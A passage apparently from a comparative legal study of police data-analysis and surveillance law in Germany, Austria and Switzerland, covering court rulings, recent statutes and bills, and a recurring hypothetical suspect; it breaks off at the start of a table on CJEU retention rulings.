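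The same thing happened with other authorities. The civil-rights organisation GFF challenged Hesse's law on its domestic intelligence service in 2019. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court set out general standards in a case about Bavaria's law, and Hesse amended its own the following year. GFF maintained its complaint, and in September 2024 the court struck down large parts of the amended version. Two months later it found fault with police law in North Rhine-Westphalia. In *Long-term observations involving the taking and recording of images* (2025), the court allowed such observations to continue only above a minimum threshold.

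These cases also count against Miller to some extent, because the complainants kept winning. The court also sets some limits that no statute can override. The police may not target the core of private life or watch a person so completely that they could reconstruct his whole life, and the state may not stockpile personal data for purposes it hasn't decided on. The main weakness is that protection depends on somebody suing over each new version of a law, and the court reviews only what the complainants manage to challenge. In 2023 it did not review Hesse's rules on transparency and legal protection.

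Other critics complain of the opposite, that the court has made police law too complicated. Judge Wilhelm Schluckebier, who dissented from parts of the 2016 judgment, thought the majority was replacing parliament's judgment with its own and prescribing too much detail. The court went further in 2023. It discussed eight ways to limit the data and six aspects of the method but didn't say how much any of them counts. A legislature that limits the data but allows several automatic steps can't be sure which level of the scale it has reached until the court rules.

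Specialists also had trouble interpreting Hesse's law. The data protection officers of Hesse and of the federal government had both written to the court on the assumption that the state's general rules on purpose limitation did not apply to case files in the analysis. At the hearing, the Hessian officer and the interior ministry agreed that the rules did apply. If the officials who supervise the police can't tell from the statute whether the rules apply, police officers probably can't either.

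The best reply is that the complications are largely optional. A legislature can require an identifiable danger to life for every analysis, which leaves officers one test to learn. The fourteen points matter when a state wants its police to search earlier, and it seems fair that whoever wants the exception should have to work out its limits. But even a single test may not be easy to apply. After September 2001, courts in different cities reached opposite conclusions about whether the same nationwide search met the test of "present danger".

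The rule on reusing data is harder to defend as workable. It requires the police to know how they obtained each record, so every record needs a label. More than six years after the court laid down the rule, the participants in the Hessian case reported that labelling was not possible in the system holding the case files, the largest source of bystanders' data. Until that changes, officers can't apply the rule to those files, so it doesn't protect the people in them.

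## German police data analysis laws since 2023

After the Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling, Hesse and Hamburg rewrote the provisions it had faulted, and other legislatures began drafting their own. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of federal and state bills. He writes that the judgment resembled nearly three dozen earlier ones on the security authorities' data powers, because the judges again asked for improvements without rejecting the instrument itself.

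Under the court's scale, legislators could comply in either of two ways. They could require at least an identifiable danger to something as important as life and keep the data and methods broad, or they could let the police search earlier and limit the data and methods by statute. Four Länder whose police have, or will get, a data analysis platform combined the two approaches to different degrees.

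| | Hesse | North Rhine-Westphalia | Bavaria | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest trigger | Serious offences in prospect, short of an identifiable danger | Identifiable danger of an offence with a maximum sentence above five years | Further offences from the list that allows secret computer searches | Specific facts suggesting that particularly serious offences are planned |
| Data | Lawfully stored police data | Lawfully stored police data; data from bugged homes or searched computers only in a present danger to life, limb or freedom | The police's own systems, but only four kinds of system for the weaker triggers | Police files, plus phone traffic data and seized devices if the case requires it; nothing from bugged homes or searched computers |
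| Victims and witnesses | Partly excluded | Covered | Covered | Excluded from case management data |
| Self-learning systems | Allowed since December 2024, on conditions | Allowed, on conditions | Banned | No express ban |
| Who approves | The police, without a judge | Authorised users, who log their reasons | Senior police, for the weaker triggers | Head of a police headquarters, in writing |
| Status | In force, challenged in two courts | In force since December 2025 | In force since August 2024, challenged | In force since December 2025 |

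### How the Länder used the scale

Article 61a of Bavaria's police act, *Besondere technische Mittel zur anlassbezogenen Zusammenführung von Daten*, lets the police combine less data when their reason is weaker. They may combine data from all their own systems if a person's life, the state or critical infrastructure faces a concrete danger, or what Bavaria calls an impending danger (roughly the court's identifiable danger). If the danger is urgent, they may add recordings from bugged homes. Weaker reasons include threats to someone's health, threats by professional gangs to property, and threats to cultural treasures of more than regional importance. For these, the police may search only four kinds of police system and must leave out DNA profiles, fingerprints, audio and video files, and anything from a bugged home or a secretly searched computer.

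The case management system is one of the four kinds, and in Hesse it was the main source of data on witnesses and complainants. Bavaria has therefore removed the most sensitive data but kept the data on most bystanders.

Bavaria's lowest trigger is more doubtful. It lets the police search to prevent offences on the list for secret computer searches, if facts suggest that similar offences will follow within a foreseeable time. This is close to the temporary rule that the court wrote for Hesse in 2023. But the court also required that the expected offences endanger people's lives or health or the security of the state, and Bavaria left that out. The list includes counterfeiting and gang theft, which usually do not endanger anyone's life. Under the court's scale, a search always needs either a very important interest or an identifiable danger, and a Bavarian search to prevent counterfeiting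 might have neither.

Baden-Württemberg gave uninvolved people more protection. Its *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) separates convicted people, suspects and their contacts from everyone else, and keeps the case management data of everyone else out of the analysis. The protection does not cover every file, so a witness named in the records of a murder inquiry can still appear. It also works only if the police can tell these groups apart in their own files. The statute therefore requires the interior ministry to publish rules for sorting and labelling records, although the participants in the Hessian case had said that case files could not be sorted and labelled.

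The same act contains other controls that are rare elsewhere. Officers must start each search by hand, using criteria drawn from the facts of a case. The ministry must report to a parliamentary committee at least every three months and tell the public each year how many analyses the police ran. The police must notify anyone they took further measures against because of an analysis.

Yet the act may have a gap at its lowest trigger, which requires neither a foreseeable time nor a known type of attack. To compensate for this low threshold, the police must leave out radio cell data and intercepted communications. But the court also said that a law allowing searches before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems, and the act only forbids discriminatory algorithms.

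North Rhine-Westphalia combines a stricter threshold for analysis with looser limits on the method. Under the *Achtes Gesetz zur Änderung des Polizeigesetzes des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2025), officers may run an analysis to prevent offences only if specific facts indicate that a person will soon commit a particularly serious offence of a known type, or if a person's conduct makes a terrorist offence specifically probable. This repeats the court's definition of identifiable danger almost word for word. The law requires no danger for an analysis that isn't meant to reveal anything about individuals. The software may work independently and learn, but the police must prevent discriminatory algorithms and keep the method traceable "as far as technically possible". That qualification weakens the safeguard for the systems that are hardest to trace, which need it most. The Land's data protection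 officer must review the logs regularly.

The laws differ on the rumour from the bar that "someone" wants to do something with explosives at the station one day. Officers in Düsseldorf could not run a search to prevent the attack, since nothing points to a foreseeable time. Officers in Munich could not either, because there is no earlier offence to be repeated and no identifiable danger. In Stuttgart, an officer could argue that the talk is a specific fact suggesting a particularly serious offence. If a court agreed, the officer could search, but the results would not include the chemistry teacher who reported the break-in at her school. Once the informant names Brandt and the guard remembers him, police in all three cities could search, and the teacher could appear in the results in Düsseldorf and Munich.

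Hamburg has replaced the provision that the court voided. Berlin's parliament passed a new police law in December 2025 that covers automated data analysis and software that watches people directly. GFF (2025) objected to the draft's plans for video surveillance at crime-ridden places, near vulnerable buildings and at public events, where software would look for unusual patterns of behaviour. It feared that the software would flag homeless people or people with physical disabilities as dangerous because they move differently. It also complained that the draft set no higher threshold, such as the prevention of serious offences, for the automated part of the surveillance.

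In early 2026, Lower Saxony's parliament was examining a government bill that would create the Land's own police data analysis power. In a statement on the bill, Pfeffer (2026) called the power extremely intrusive and pointed out that the Land must also respect European law. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) adds that such tools will regularly count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

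### Three federal bills

The Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police don't yet have a comparable power. Investigators in criminal cases don't have one either, because the code of criminal procedure allows only a simple machine comparison of data. The federal government introduced three bills in the Bundestag in 2026 to change this. One would give the two police forces new powers, another covers criminal procedure, and a companion bill on international terrorism contains the police powers that need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments.

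The police bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), would let the Federal Criminal Police Office join and analyse all data it may access for its work. As the central office supporting the other police forces, it could do so when specific facts support the suspicion that somebody has committed an offence on the list of those that can justify phone taps, and the offence is serious in the individual case. It could also do so when facts suggest that a person will soon commit such an offence, of a type already known, against the state, against someone's life, limb or freedom, or against valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving.

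The bill's preventive trigger again follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger, but the bill doesn't list the databases the software may use or exclude self-learning systems. In 2023 the court left open whether an identifiable danger is enough without such limits, so the government is relying on a favourable answer.

The bill would also let the office target an analysis at suspects and people responsible for a danger. It could target possible witnesses, possible victims and people who gave the police information too, provided that their interests don't outweigh the purpose. For example, a woman who called a hotline about Brandt could become the starting point of a link search. The office's president, a deputy or a legally qualified member of staff would order the analysis, without needing a judge's approval.

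The other bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would give prosecutors and police the same tool for solving crimes. They would need specific facts supporting the suspicion of an offence that is on the list of crimes permitting phone taps and is serious in the individual case. A punishable attempt would be enough, as would preparing the offence by committing another one. Investigators would have to start each analysis by hand and use search terms from the facts of a case, which would rule out searching the whole data pool for statistical anomalies. The police bill's provision on the central office has no such clause, so an agency could face a stricter rule on method when it investigates a murder than when it tries to prevent one.

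Under the bill, the data used in criminal cases could include general case files and police messages, and, if necessary, material from seized devices, phone taps and traffic data collected in other proceedings. Only data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers would be excluded. Investigators need a judge's approval for a new phone tap, but they would not need it to run the results of old taps through the software. They would only have to write down their reasons.

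Both bills also allow biometric searches of the internet, in which software compares, for example, a photo of a wanted man with publicly accessible pictures. The threshold is lower than for data analysis because any offence of considerable importance is enough, and the offences on the phone-tap list are only examples. The police must show that other methods would be hopeless or much harder, and they may not search live feeds. A public prosecutor orders the search in criminal cases, but in an emergency officers can order it themselves if a prosecutor decides within 48 hours. The Federal Criminal Police Office would also get a similar power to protect politicians and their guests. It would need a court order only to send the pictures to a company or authority outside the European Union.

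The government says officers may already search for a face by hand with ordinary search engines, because merely reading public information rarely interferes with anyone's rights. It accepts that software changes this, since an automated comparison may affect many uninvolved people. But the bill's conditions concern the offence and the person sought. The software could check and discard someone's holiday pictures even if she had given no reason for the check, and the police would not notify her.

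The police bill would allow one use of personal data with no intervention threshold, so neither a danger nor a suspicion would be necessary. The Federal Criminal Police Office could use its records to test and train software, including self-learning systems, whenever its work requires this, especially if anonymising the data would take disproportionate effort. It could pass the records to private companies, even abroad, as long as the recipients are bound to secrecy. The government would exclude only data from the most intrusive measures, such as bugging homes. It expects to spend 20.7 million euros on the platform itself in 2027 and 20 million in 2028, plus running costs that rise to 27 million a year by 2030.

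The Bundestag held the first reading in July 2026, and its interior committee heard experts on 21 September. The bills had not become law by 20 October, when the Bundestag notice *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) described the powers as planned and reported a government answer on how they would protect the core of private life.

### Live cameras and secret services

A different federal law has already passed. On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag modernised the act governing the Federal Police, who guard borders, airports and railways. The coalition had voted for the law in July, but the law needed a majority of all members and got it only at the second attempt (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026). Members voted without a debate on the version amended by the interior committee (Hausding, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*,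 2026). The Bundesrat consented the same day (Rhein-Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

The law lets the Federal Police use live face recognition at stations and other places they guard, in what taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) describes as special danger situations. On the Friday morning when Brandt leaves his garage with the rucksack, cameras on the concourse could compare every passing face with his. The police would have good reason to look for Brandt but none connected to the other travellers. The rule's strictness depends on what counts as a special danger situation. If officials accepted a general terrorist threat as one, the cameras could run for months, and the threshold would be close to the one the court rejected for the 2001 profile search.

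The act also extends checks without suspicion, which the government had proposed for areas where weapons are forbidden. Before the act, such a ban bound everyone, but an officer generally needed a further reason to check a particular traveller. The argument for these checks resembles the one for traffic stops, except that taking a train is hardly a risky activity people choose. It is closer to the argument for airport screening, and would be stronger if officers had to check everybody or pick people at random.

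The intelligence services have always worked under looser thresholds than the police. They may observe people before there is any danger, because they can't arrest anyone or search a home. In its 2022 ruling on Bavaria's service, the Federal Constitutional Court compensated for this by restricting data transfers. A service may give the police information it gathered secretly only to protect a particularly weighty interest, and only if there is at least an identifiable danger. It may give such information to prosecutors only if specific facts support the suspicion of a particularly serious offence. If a reform weakened these rules, the police could obtain through the services what they may not collect themselves, and analysis software would make such transfers far more useful.

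### Why not use fewer data?

Legislators could have avoided many of these disputes by limiting the data the software could search. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the court showed legislators in detail how to make an analysis less intrusive, and that limiting which databases are searched is particularly effective. They find it hard to understand why legislators have used this option so little. *Welche Daten?*, a Verfassungsblog post of August 2024, had already argued that an earlier federal draft needed tighter limits on the data to protect uninvolved people.

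The statutes mostly support them. Bavaria removed sensitive types of data but kept the case files, and the federal bill on criminal procedure expressly includes these files. Baden-Württemberg is the best counterexample, but it excludes only one kind of file.

The court's own scale partly explains this. A legislature that requires an identifiable danger to life may be able to keep all its data, so it has little incentive to give any up. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to laws that let the police search earlier, such as Bavaria's. Excluding witnesses one by one is also difficult in practice, because it requires labels that many systems lack. Leaving out the whole case management system would need no labels, but the police would lose many of the links they want the software to find. Legislators have evidently considered that loss too great, though they could have reserved the case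 files for the gravest dangers. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to an earlier step, the permanent merging of police data. He considers it a serious interference in its own right, and the statutes allow it without setting storage periods or thresholds.

### The pending complaints

The Federal Constitutional Court will have to decide whether the new laws are constitutional. GFF has challenged Hesse's rewritten provision, arguing that it doesn't limit the origin, amount or type of data and that its purpose limitation is inadequate. GFF also argues that the law doesn't do enough to exclude uninvolved people, because their data can still reach the platform through case files, phone traffic data and other collections.

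This last objection depends on who counts as uninvolved. The exclusion protects almost nobody if the police still read the word as the Hessian interior ministry did in 2022, when it counted nobody in the files as uninvolved. The hackers' association CCC objects that statutory terms such as "automated data analysis" cover both a simple query and an opaque self-learning system, so the depth of the intrusion depends on which software the police install.

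Hesse also has to defend its law before its own constitutional court. Kalscheuer and Harding (2025), in *Normenkontrollantrag*, challenge the data analysis provision and several other police powers on behalf of the Green group in the state parliament. Their application concerns the December 2024 version, which no longer contains the earlier restrictions on artificial intelligence. The government's stated aim of widening the uses of hessenDATA explains how the law is useful, but the dispute is about whether the burden it imposes is excessive.

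Moini (2025), *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, is a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's Article 61a. GFF's lawyer filed it for eight complainants on 22 July 2025, just within the one-year limit for challenging a statute. It challenges the power to avert dangers and, separately, the power to prevent further offences. GFF argues that the police may search too early, that the search covers people who gave the police no reason to search, and that the law does too little to protect people from the software's mistakes.

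In its bill to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's government maintained that Article 61a takes the 2023 judgment into account and allows searches only within the police's own data. It can point to the ban on self-learning systems, the short list of databases for weaker triggers and a rule that officers may see only results that match their search terms. Hesse had none of these limits in 2018. They do less to address the lack of a requirement that the expected offences endanger somebody, or the presence of witnesses in the case files.

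An earlier complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Moini 2022), challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's provision on behalf of six people, among them lawyers and a journalist. The Land rewrote the condition for running a search in December 2025, so a judgment on the old wording would have little bearing on the searches its police run now. The two newer complaints could settle more, because if the court decides whether an identifiable danger is enough to open every police file to the software, its answer will also apply to the federal bills.

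## Austria and Switzerland

In Austria the limit on the police comes largely from the criminal code. The Security Police Act (Sicherheitspolizeigesetz), in force since 1993, ties many police powers to a "dangerous attack". Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (2019), set out the definition in a judgment on number-plate cameras. Someone must threaten a protected interest by deliberately committing an offence that the state prosecutes without a request from the victim. Preparation also counts if it is suited to bringing about the threat and the offence is to follow soon.

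The act's wider term is general danger, which exists when there is a dangerous attack or when three or more people have joined together to keep committing offences. A German lawyer could easily misread the term, because in Germany a general threat is what the Federal Constitutional Court found insufficient to justify the profile search of 2001.

This threshold is fairly easy to apply, because an officer can look up the offence, but it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Somebody who steals a bicycle commits a dangerous attack, just as a bomber does. A separate proportionality clause is meant to correct for this by requiring the police to choose the mildest effective means and to consider whether a measure affects the source of the danger or a bystander.

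### Earlier than an attack

Brandt's boast to his friends and his question to the guard would not yet be a dangerous attack. The Austrian parliament has gradually allowed the police to start earlier. The power of "investigating a danger" lets them find out where a threat comes from and what they need to know to avert it. In 2000 parliament added the "extended investigation of threats", which lets them observe a group that has not attacked anyone, if its structure and surroundings make serious violence likely, especially violence with a political or religious motive. Parliament extended this power to cover individuals in 2012 and moved it into a separate law on state security in 2016.

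For a single person, that law now requires a well-founded suspicion that he will carry out the kind of attack that endangers the constitutional order. State security officers could probably watch Brandt based on the informant's report, which is roughly when German police would have an identifiable danger. They must first get permission from the legal protection officer, an independent official at the interior ministry who reviews secret measures on behalf of people who don't know about them.

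Austria is stricter than Germany about profile searches. The police may compare databases for the features of an unknown offender only in a criminal investigation and with a court's approval. The Security Police Act forbids such comparisons to avert danger, so Austrian police could not use them to search preventively for sleepers. The ban covers comparing one set of data with another, and it is less clear how it applies to software that has already merged the sets.

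The constitution also limits parliament. Austria gave a right to data protection constitutional rank in 1978, five years before the German census judgment. The European Convention on Human Rights also has constitutional rank in Austria, whereas in Germany it ranks as an ordinary federal statute. A law that lets an authority process personal data must state when and for which task it may do so, precisely enough that anyone can foresee the processing. The data protection right allows interference only in the mildest form that achieves the aim, so Austrian judges apply a stricter proportionality test than the convention requires.

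### Phone records, 2014

Austria implemented the European directive on retaining phone and internet records in 2011. From April 2012 companies had to keep everyone's traffic data for six months. The government of the state of Carinthia, an employee of a phone company and more than 11,000 other people challenged the law in the Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof). The court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the directive in April 2014. On 27 June 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down the Austrian law.

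The law covered practically the whole population, and almost none of these people had given the state a reason to record them. The Verfassungsgerichtshof explained in 2019, when it returned to its ruling on the law, that to fight serious crime, the state may still store data on people who have given it no reason to, if the law has strict rules on storage, deletion and access. The Austrian rules also let the authorities use the records for lesser offences, and a check by the legal protection officer could not replace a judge's control over access.

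The German court had said much the same in 2010, but the Austrian parliament responded differently to its defeat. In 2018 it introduced a procedure often called a quick freeze. If there is an initial suspicion of certain offences, a prosecutor can order companies to stop deleting particular data for up to twelve months, and investigators need a further order to see the data. Suspicion therefore comes before storage, but investigators can't recover whatever a company had already deleted.

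### Cars, motorways and phones, 2019

The same parliament passed a "security package" in 2018, under a coalition of the conservative ÖVP and the right-wing FPÖ. Sixty-one members of the National Council, the lower house, and 21 members of the Bundesrat, the upper house, challenged parts of it. On 11 December 2019 the Verfassungsgerichtshof struck down three new powers.

Police could already use hidden number-plate readers to search for a particular person or thing for up to a month. The new law dropped the time limit and let cameras record the plate, make, colour and driver of any vehicle, anywhere on the road. Police could keep all the records for two weeks, including those of cars that nobody was looking for. Austria had about seven million registered motor vehicles at the time, any of which could have passed such a camera.

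The government defended the two-week storage period by arguing that people often report a stolen car late, for example after a weekend or a holiday. If plate readers immediately deleted every plate that didn't match, the police would lose the record of a stolen car that passed before it was reported. The government also said that the police could use the data only if a plate matched one they were searching for.

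The judges, however, read the restriction to plates as applying only to comparisons with the lists of wanted cars and people. To avert or solve dangerous attacks, the police could search all the stored pictures in any way they chose. Such pictures show where people were, who was in the car with them and who drove to a demonstration, and together they can reveal a person's movements and tastes. The cameras were hidden, so drivers could not know what the police held. The judges shared the German court's worry that people who feel watched will hold back from using other rights.

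The decisive flaw was that the police could use the cameras against any dangerous attack, including the pettiest theft. Even the search for stolen cars, the government's main example, did not usually involve a threat grave enough to justify recording everyone. The judges therefore found the capture itself disproportionate. They rejected the storage for the same reason, and because no judge controlled access to the data. The government replied that people could complain to the data protection authority, but people can't complain about a recording they don't know about.

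The package also gave the police access to data from the cameras that measure average speed over a stretch of Austrian motorway. Until then, the authorities could use the data only to calculate speed and punish speeding drivers. Under the new law, they had to hand over the data on every passing vehicle, before identifying the speeders, whenever the regional police asked. The government argued that if the data could be used to catch speeders, it should also be available to catch criminals. This overlooks purpose limitation, because the reason for measuring a driver's speed does not justify comparing her plate with a wanted list. In its press summary, *Kfz-Kennzeichenerfassung und „Bundestrojaner“ verfassungswidrig* (2019), the Verfassungsgerichtshof recalled that it had demanded strict purpose limitation for these cameras in 2007. It struck down the new rule because the rule did not restrict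 the police to serious crimes.

The third power would have let investigators secretly install a program on a suspect's phone or computer to read encrypted messages. They would have needed a suspicion and a judge's approval, but the program would also have exposed many uninvolved people, such as everyone who wrote to the suspect. The judges considered it more intrusive than any other surveillance in the code of criminal procedure, because a person's use of a computer reveals their opinions, preferences and way of life. It too covered offences that were not serious enough to justify it. The legal protection officer was supposed to supervise the operation, but the law did not ensure that he could do so while it was running.

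To install the program, officers could have broken into homes and searched them in secret. This violated an 1862 law that requires the authorities to inform people who did not witness a search within 24 hours.

The court struck down all three powers with immediate effect, giving parliament no time to amend them, and added that the earlier provisions would not come back into force. The police lost even the older, narrower power to use plate readers. The court's reasoning leaves parliament more room than the outcome does. According to the English summary by the Verfassungsgerichtshof, such measures may be suitable for fighting crime and terrorism, but become disproportionate when they extend to property crime. The judges did not have to decide whether plate cameras limited to terrorism would be constitutional.

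### Trying again

In the summer of 2024 the ÖVP, by then governing with the Greens, proposed a new power to scan number plates. Dominik Reisinger, a Social Democrat whose party had helped bring the 2019 case, attacked the plan in the Austrian Bundesrat that July. He said it would also allow searches of people and vehicles without a specific reason and give all security authorities access to all police data. He added that the constitutional lawyers in the Chancellery had severely criticized the draft over several pages.

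Supporters and critics disagreed about why the earlier power had failed. In the Nationalrat in 2024, a member on the critics' side told Georg Bürstmayr of the Greens that he had not read the judgment to the end, since data storage was only one of several reasons. The member was right that there were other reasons. Immediately deleting plates that produce no match addresses the objection to storage, but not the objection to recording everyone for the sake of minor offences.

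Secret access to phones came back in a different part of the law. A draft from August 2024 failed because the Greens feared misuse, according to the Oberösterreichische Nachrichten (2025). The next coalition, of the ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS, agreed on a version in 2025. Its main safeguards are the requirements of a specific threat, an order from three judges and supervision by the legal protection officer, according to Vienna.at's *Agreement on Messenger Surveillance Reached*. The National Council passed it in July 2025, and only two members of the governing parties objected, as heise online's *Austria* reports. Officials expected to use the power in about 25 to 30 cases a year.

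The new program moves the power from criminal procedure, where it was in 2018, to state security. The Bundesministerium für Inneres, Austria's interior ministry, points out that the police had never had a legal basis for reading encrypted messages to prevent an attack. The power no longer covers ordinary property crime, which answers some of the objections of 2019, but it now allows surveillance before anyone has necessarily committed an offence. A speaker from the FPÖ, which had helped pass the 2018 package but opposed the new law, complained of this in the Nationalrat in January 2026 and claimed that the government wanted to watch the whole population.

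That claim is hard to reconcile with an order for each case and a few dozen cases a year. A better argument is that the software puts the general population at risk. To get into a phone, the state needs a security flaw that the manufacturer has not repaired, and every other phone of the same model has that flaw too. Even a measure with good grounds against one person can therefore burden people who have given no grounds for it. In heise online's *State malware comes before the Constitutional Court of Austria*, Christian Hafenecker, also of the FPÖ, accuses the government of deliberately leaving such flaws open. Campaigners had made the argument for years, and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, credits them with turning the Austrian debate towards these risks.

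The FPÖ and the Greens challenged the law before the Verfassungsgerichtshof, Austria's constitutional court. Ministers approved the government's report for the case in April 2026, according to the Bundeskanzleramt's cabinet record, *Beschlussprotokoll Nr. 48a* (2026). The judges held a hearing in June, according to Kurier's *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026). They had to consider whether a panel of judges and a stricter list of threats make up for the lack of a suspected offence.

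### Forecasts, totals and the ministry's list

Austrian scholars examined police software before the courts did. The lawyer Angelika Adensamer and the mathematician Lukas Daniel Klausner wrote about crime forecasting in Austria in 2019, and warned of biased data and self-confirming forecasts. In a 2021 article, they distinguished the "retail bias" of a prejudiced officer, who is unfair to people one at a time, from the "wholesale bias" of a skewed program, which is unfair in the same way to everyone it processes. They also argued that when an officer follows a program's advice, the organisation should be held responsible as well as the officer.

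Their distinction bears on the claim that software treats people more equally than officers do. Software does apply the same rule to everyone, but when that rule is wrong, there is no second officer who would have decided differently.

A different proposal, the handbook *HEAT*, tries to measure the whole burden of surveillance. The campaign group epicenter.works, which grew out of the protest against data retention, first published it in 2016, and Christof Tschohl, one of the complainants of 2014, co-edited it. *HEAT* takes up the idea of an overall account of surveillance from the German judgment of 2010. It lists Austria's surveillance laws, the case law and the technology that the authorities have or could get, from motorway tolls to passenger records. It then applies the same questions to each power, including whom it affects, how long the data are kept and how anyone could tell whether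 it works. The result is a checklist rather than a sum, so it needs no common unit. It can show that a power is badly designed, but not when the total burden has become too great.

An article in the July and August 2026 issue of the magazine of Austria's interior ministry (Bundesministerium für Inneres) names only one use of artificial intelligence in Austrian policing, a system that takes contactless fingerprints and compares them with existing files on the spot. It lists face recognition, case-file analysis, number-plate capture and forecasting where crimes will occur as possible uses. Other countries are testing such forecasts, according to the article. This account is incomplete, because Austria's criminal police have used software to compare suspects' faces with their files since 2020.

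European law already limits some of these uses. The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit an offence solely from a profile or personality traits. Wendehorst (2024) notes in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, an article in the ministry's police science journal, that a program may still support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. In effect, the act requires something close to a suspicion before the software may contribute. But it does not apply to national security, which, Wendehorst writes, includes preventing terrorism. The ban could therefore exclude the Austrian officers who are allowed to act earliest.

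### The Lucerne judgment

In Switzerland the cantons make police law, and their residents can challenge it directly before the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht). Fifteen people from Lucerne did so after the canton revised its police act in 2022. In *1C_63/2023*, decided on 17 October 2024, the court annulled two provisions and upheld a third only in a much narrower form.

One of the annulled provisions let the police use number-plate cameras to record every car and its occupants, compare the records with police databases and build movement profiles. The police could keep all the data for 100 days, including data that produced no match. Lucerne argued that its law was milder than others because it served only to prosecute crimes, not to prevent them, and allowed the use of stored data only for serious offences. But criminal procedure is a federal matter in Switzerland, so limiting the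 law to prosecution put it outside the canton's powers.

The only remaining purpose was the search for missing or escaped people, and the judges found the scheme disproportionate to it. In two earlier cases they had found automatic plate checks to be a serious interference, because they cover masses of people without any specific reason or suspicion. They had also held that the police must delete data on plates that produced no match immediately and without trace. In the Lucerne case, they found that a general interest in finding everyone on a wanted list did not justify checking anyone, anywhere, at any time. Lucerne's law did not specify which databases the cameras could use, for how long, or who would order and supervise their use.

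The other annulled provision let the canton join a network through which police forces across Switzerland could query each other's systems. The judges objected to the nearly unrestricted exchange of data. A statute would have to specify the purposes of the exchange, the kinds of data, who has access and when the police must delete it.

The provision that survived let the police run "analysis systems" against serial crime such as burglary. Lucerne's government explained that 20 per cent of offenders commit 80 per cent of the offences, and that the systems work well only if officers enter as much data as possible. The police had two programs mainly in mind, PICAR for property crime and PICSEL for cybercrime. To use PICAR, an analyst exports the day's possible serial offences into a spreadsheet and transfers them to the program one by one. The program stores times, places and methods in an orderly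 form, and the analyst looks for connections. The judges thought this hardly more intrusive than traditional police work.

However, the text would also have covered much more powerful software, and the canton thought it allowed face recognition. The judges regarded data mining as a serious interference in principle, because it can use sensitive data on many people, regardless of why the police collected them, and produce extensive profiles. Citing the German ruling of 2023, they noted that complex algorithms are hard to check. They also named the risks of discrimination and self-reinforcing forecasts.

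Swiss judges annul a cantonal provision only if no reasonable reading of it fits the constitution. They upheld this one by reading it narrowly, so that it covers only simple tools that people enter data into by hand and direct themselves. Systems that learn or use biometrics need an express basis in a statute.

The drawback is that an officer who reads only the police act of the Kanton Luzern will not find the limit on analysis systems. The provision on plate cameras is gone, but the wording that allows the police to operate analysis systems has not changed.

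The dispute has since moved to Zurich, where the cantonal parliament adopted data provisions on 30 March 2026. Györffy (2026) challenges them in *Beschwerde* on behalf of twelve complainants.

### Stricter and looser than Germany

Neither court has developed a scale like the German one. The Austrian judges look mainly at the seriousness of the offence and at who controls access. They are stricter than the Germans on access, since the German ruling on automated analysis did not require a judge's approval and the Länder mostly leave the decision to the police. They are also quicker to end a flawed power, whereas the German judges let Hesse keep using its software.

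The Austrian approach is less strict about the factual basis for a search. In its reasoning on number plates, the Constitutional Court said little about how strongly the facts must point to an attack before the police may search the data of people who have done nothing to prompt it. The court might uphold a law that allowed searches on weaker evidence than is needed to show an identifiable danger, if the law covered only grave crimes and required a judge's approval.

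The Swiss judges mainly ask what the legislature has expressly decided. Lucerne would need a new statute to use a learning system, even against a gang it already knew about, whereas the German court left open whether a law that requires an identifiable danger must limit the methods at all. But the Lucerne judgment sets no threshold of danger that a new Lucerne statute would have to contain. The protection also has a gap for federal statutes, which the Swiss constitution obliges the Federal Supreme Court to apply even if it considers them unconstitutional.

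## European courts and Britain

Austria's phone records law was struck down in 2014, after the EU's highest court annulled the directive it was based on. That court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, including the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for 27 member states. A separate court in Strasbourg, the European Court of Human Rights, hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, including Switzerland and Britain.

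Both courts have had to decide when a state may collect data about people it has no reason to suspect. The Court of Justice of the European Union looks for an objective link between the data and a threat, while the European Court of Human Rights pays more attention to whether rules and independent bodies control officials at each step.

### The link that Luxembourg asks for

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU objected that the directive made companies store the records of practically everyone in Europe, including people whose conduct had not even a remote link with serious crime. The directive did not require any connection between the data and a threat. The judges suggested ways to create one, such as limiting storage to a particular period, area or circle of people likely to be involved in a serious crime. They also criticised the lack of limits on access. Because they listed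 several flaws together, governments could still hope that strict access rules would make up for storing everybody's data, as the German court had held in 2010.

In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British laws, the CJEU held that a state may not order the storage of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, however serious the crime and however strict the rules on access. Storage must be targeted, and objective evidence must show that the data of the chosen group are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime.

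A place can supply that link. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by French and Belgian campaigners among others, the court named airports, stations and other crowded places as areas where a state could order companies to keep communications records. Such an order could cover everyone who makes a call at Brandt's station. This resembles the compromise in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in 1999, where the judges accepted that some places justify a brief check of anybody.

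The 2020 ruling also graded storage by its purpose, and a ruling of 2024 changed the lowest grade.

| Purpose | What companies may have to store |
|---|---|
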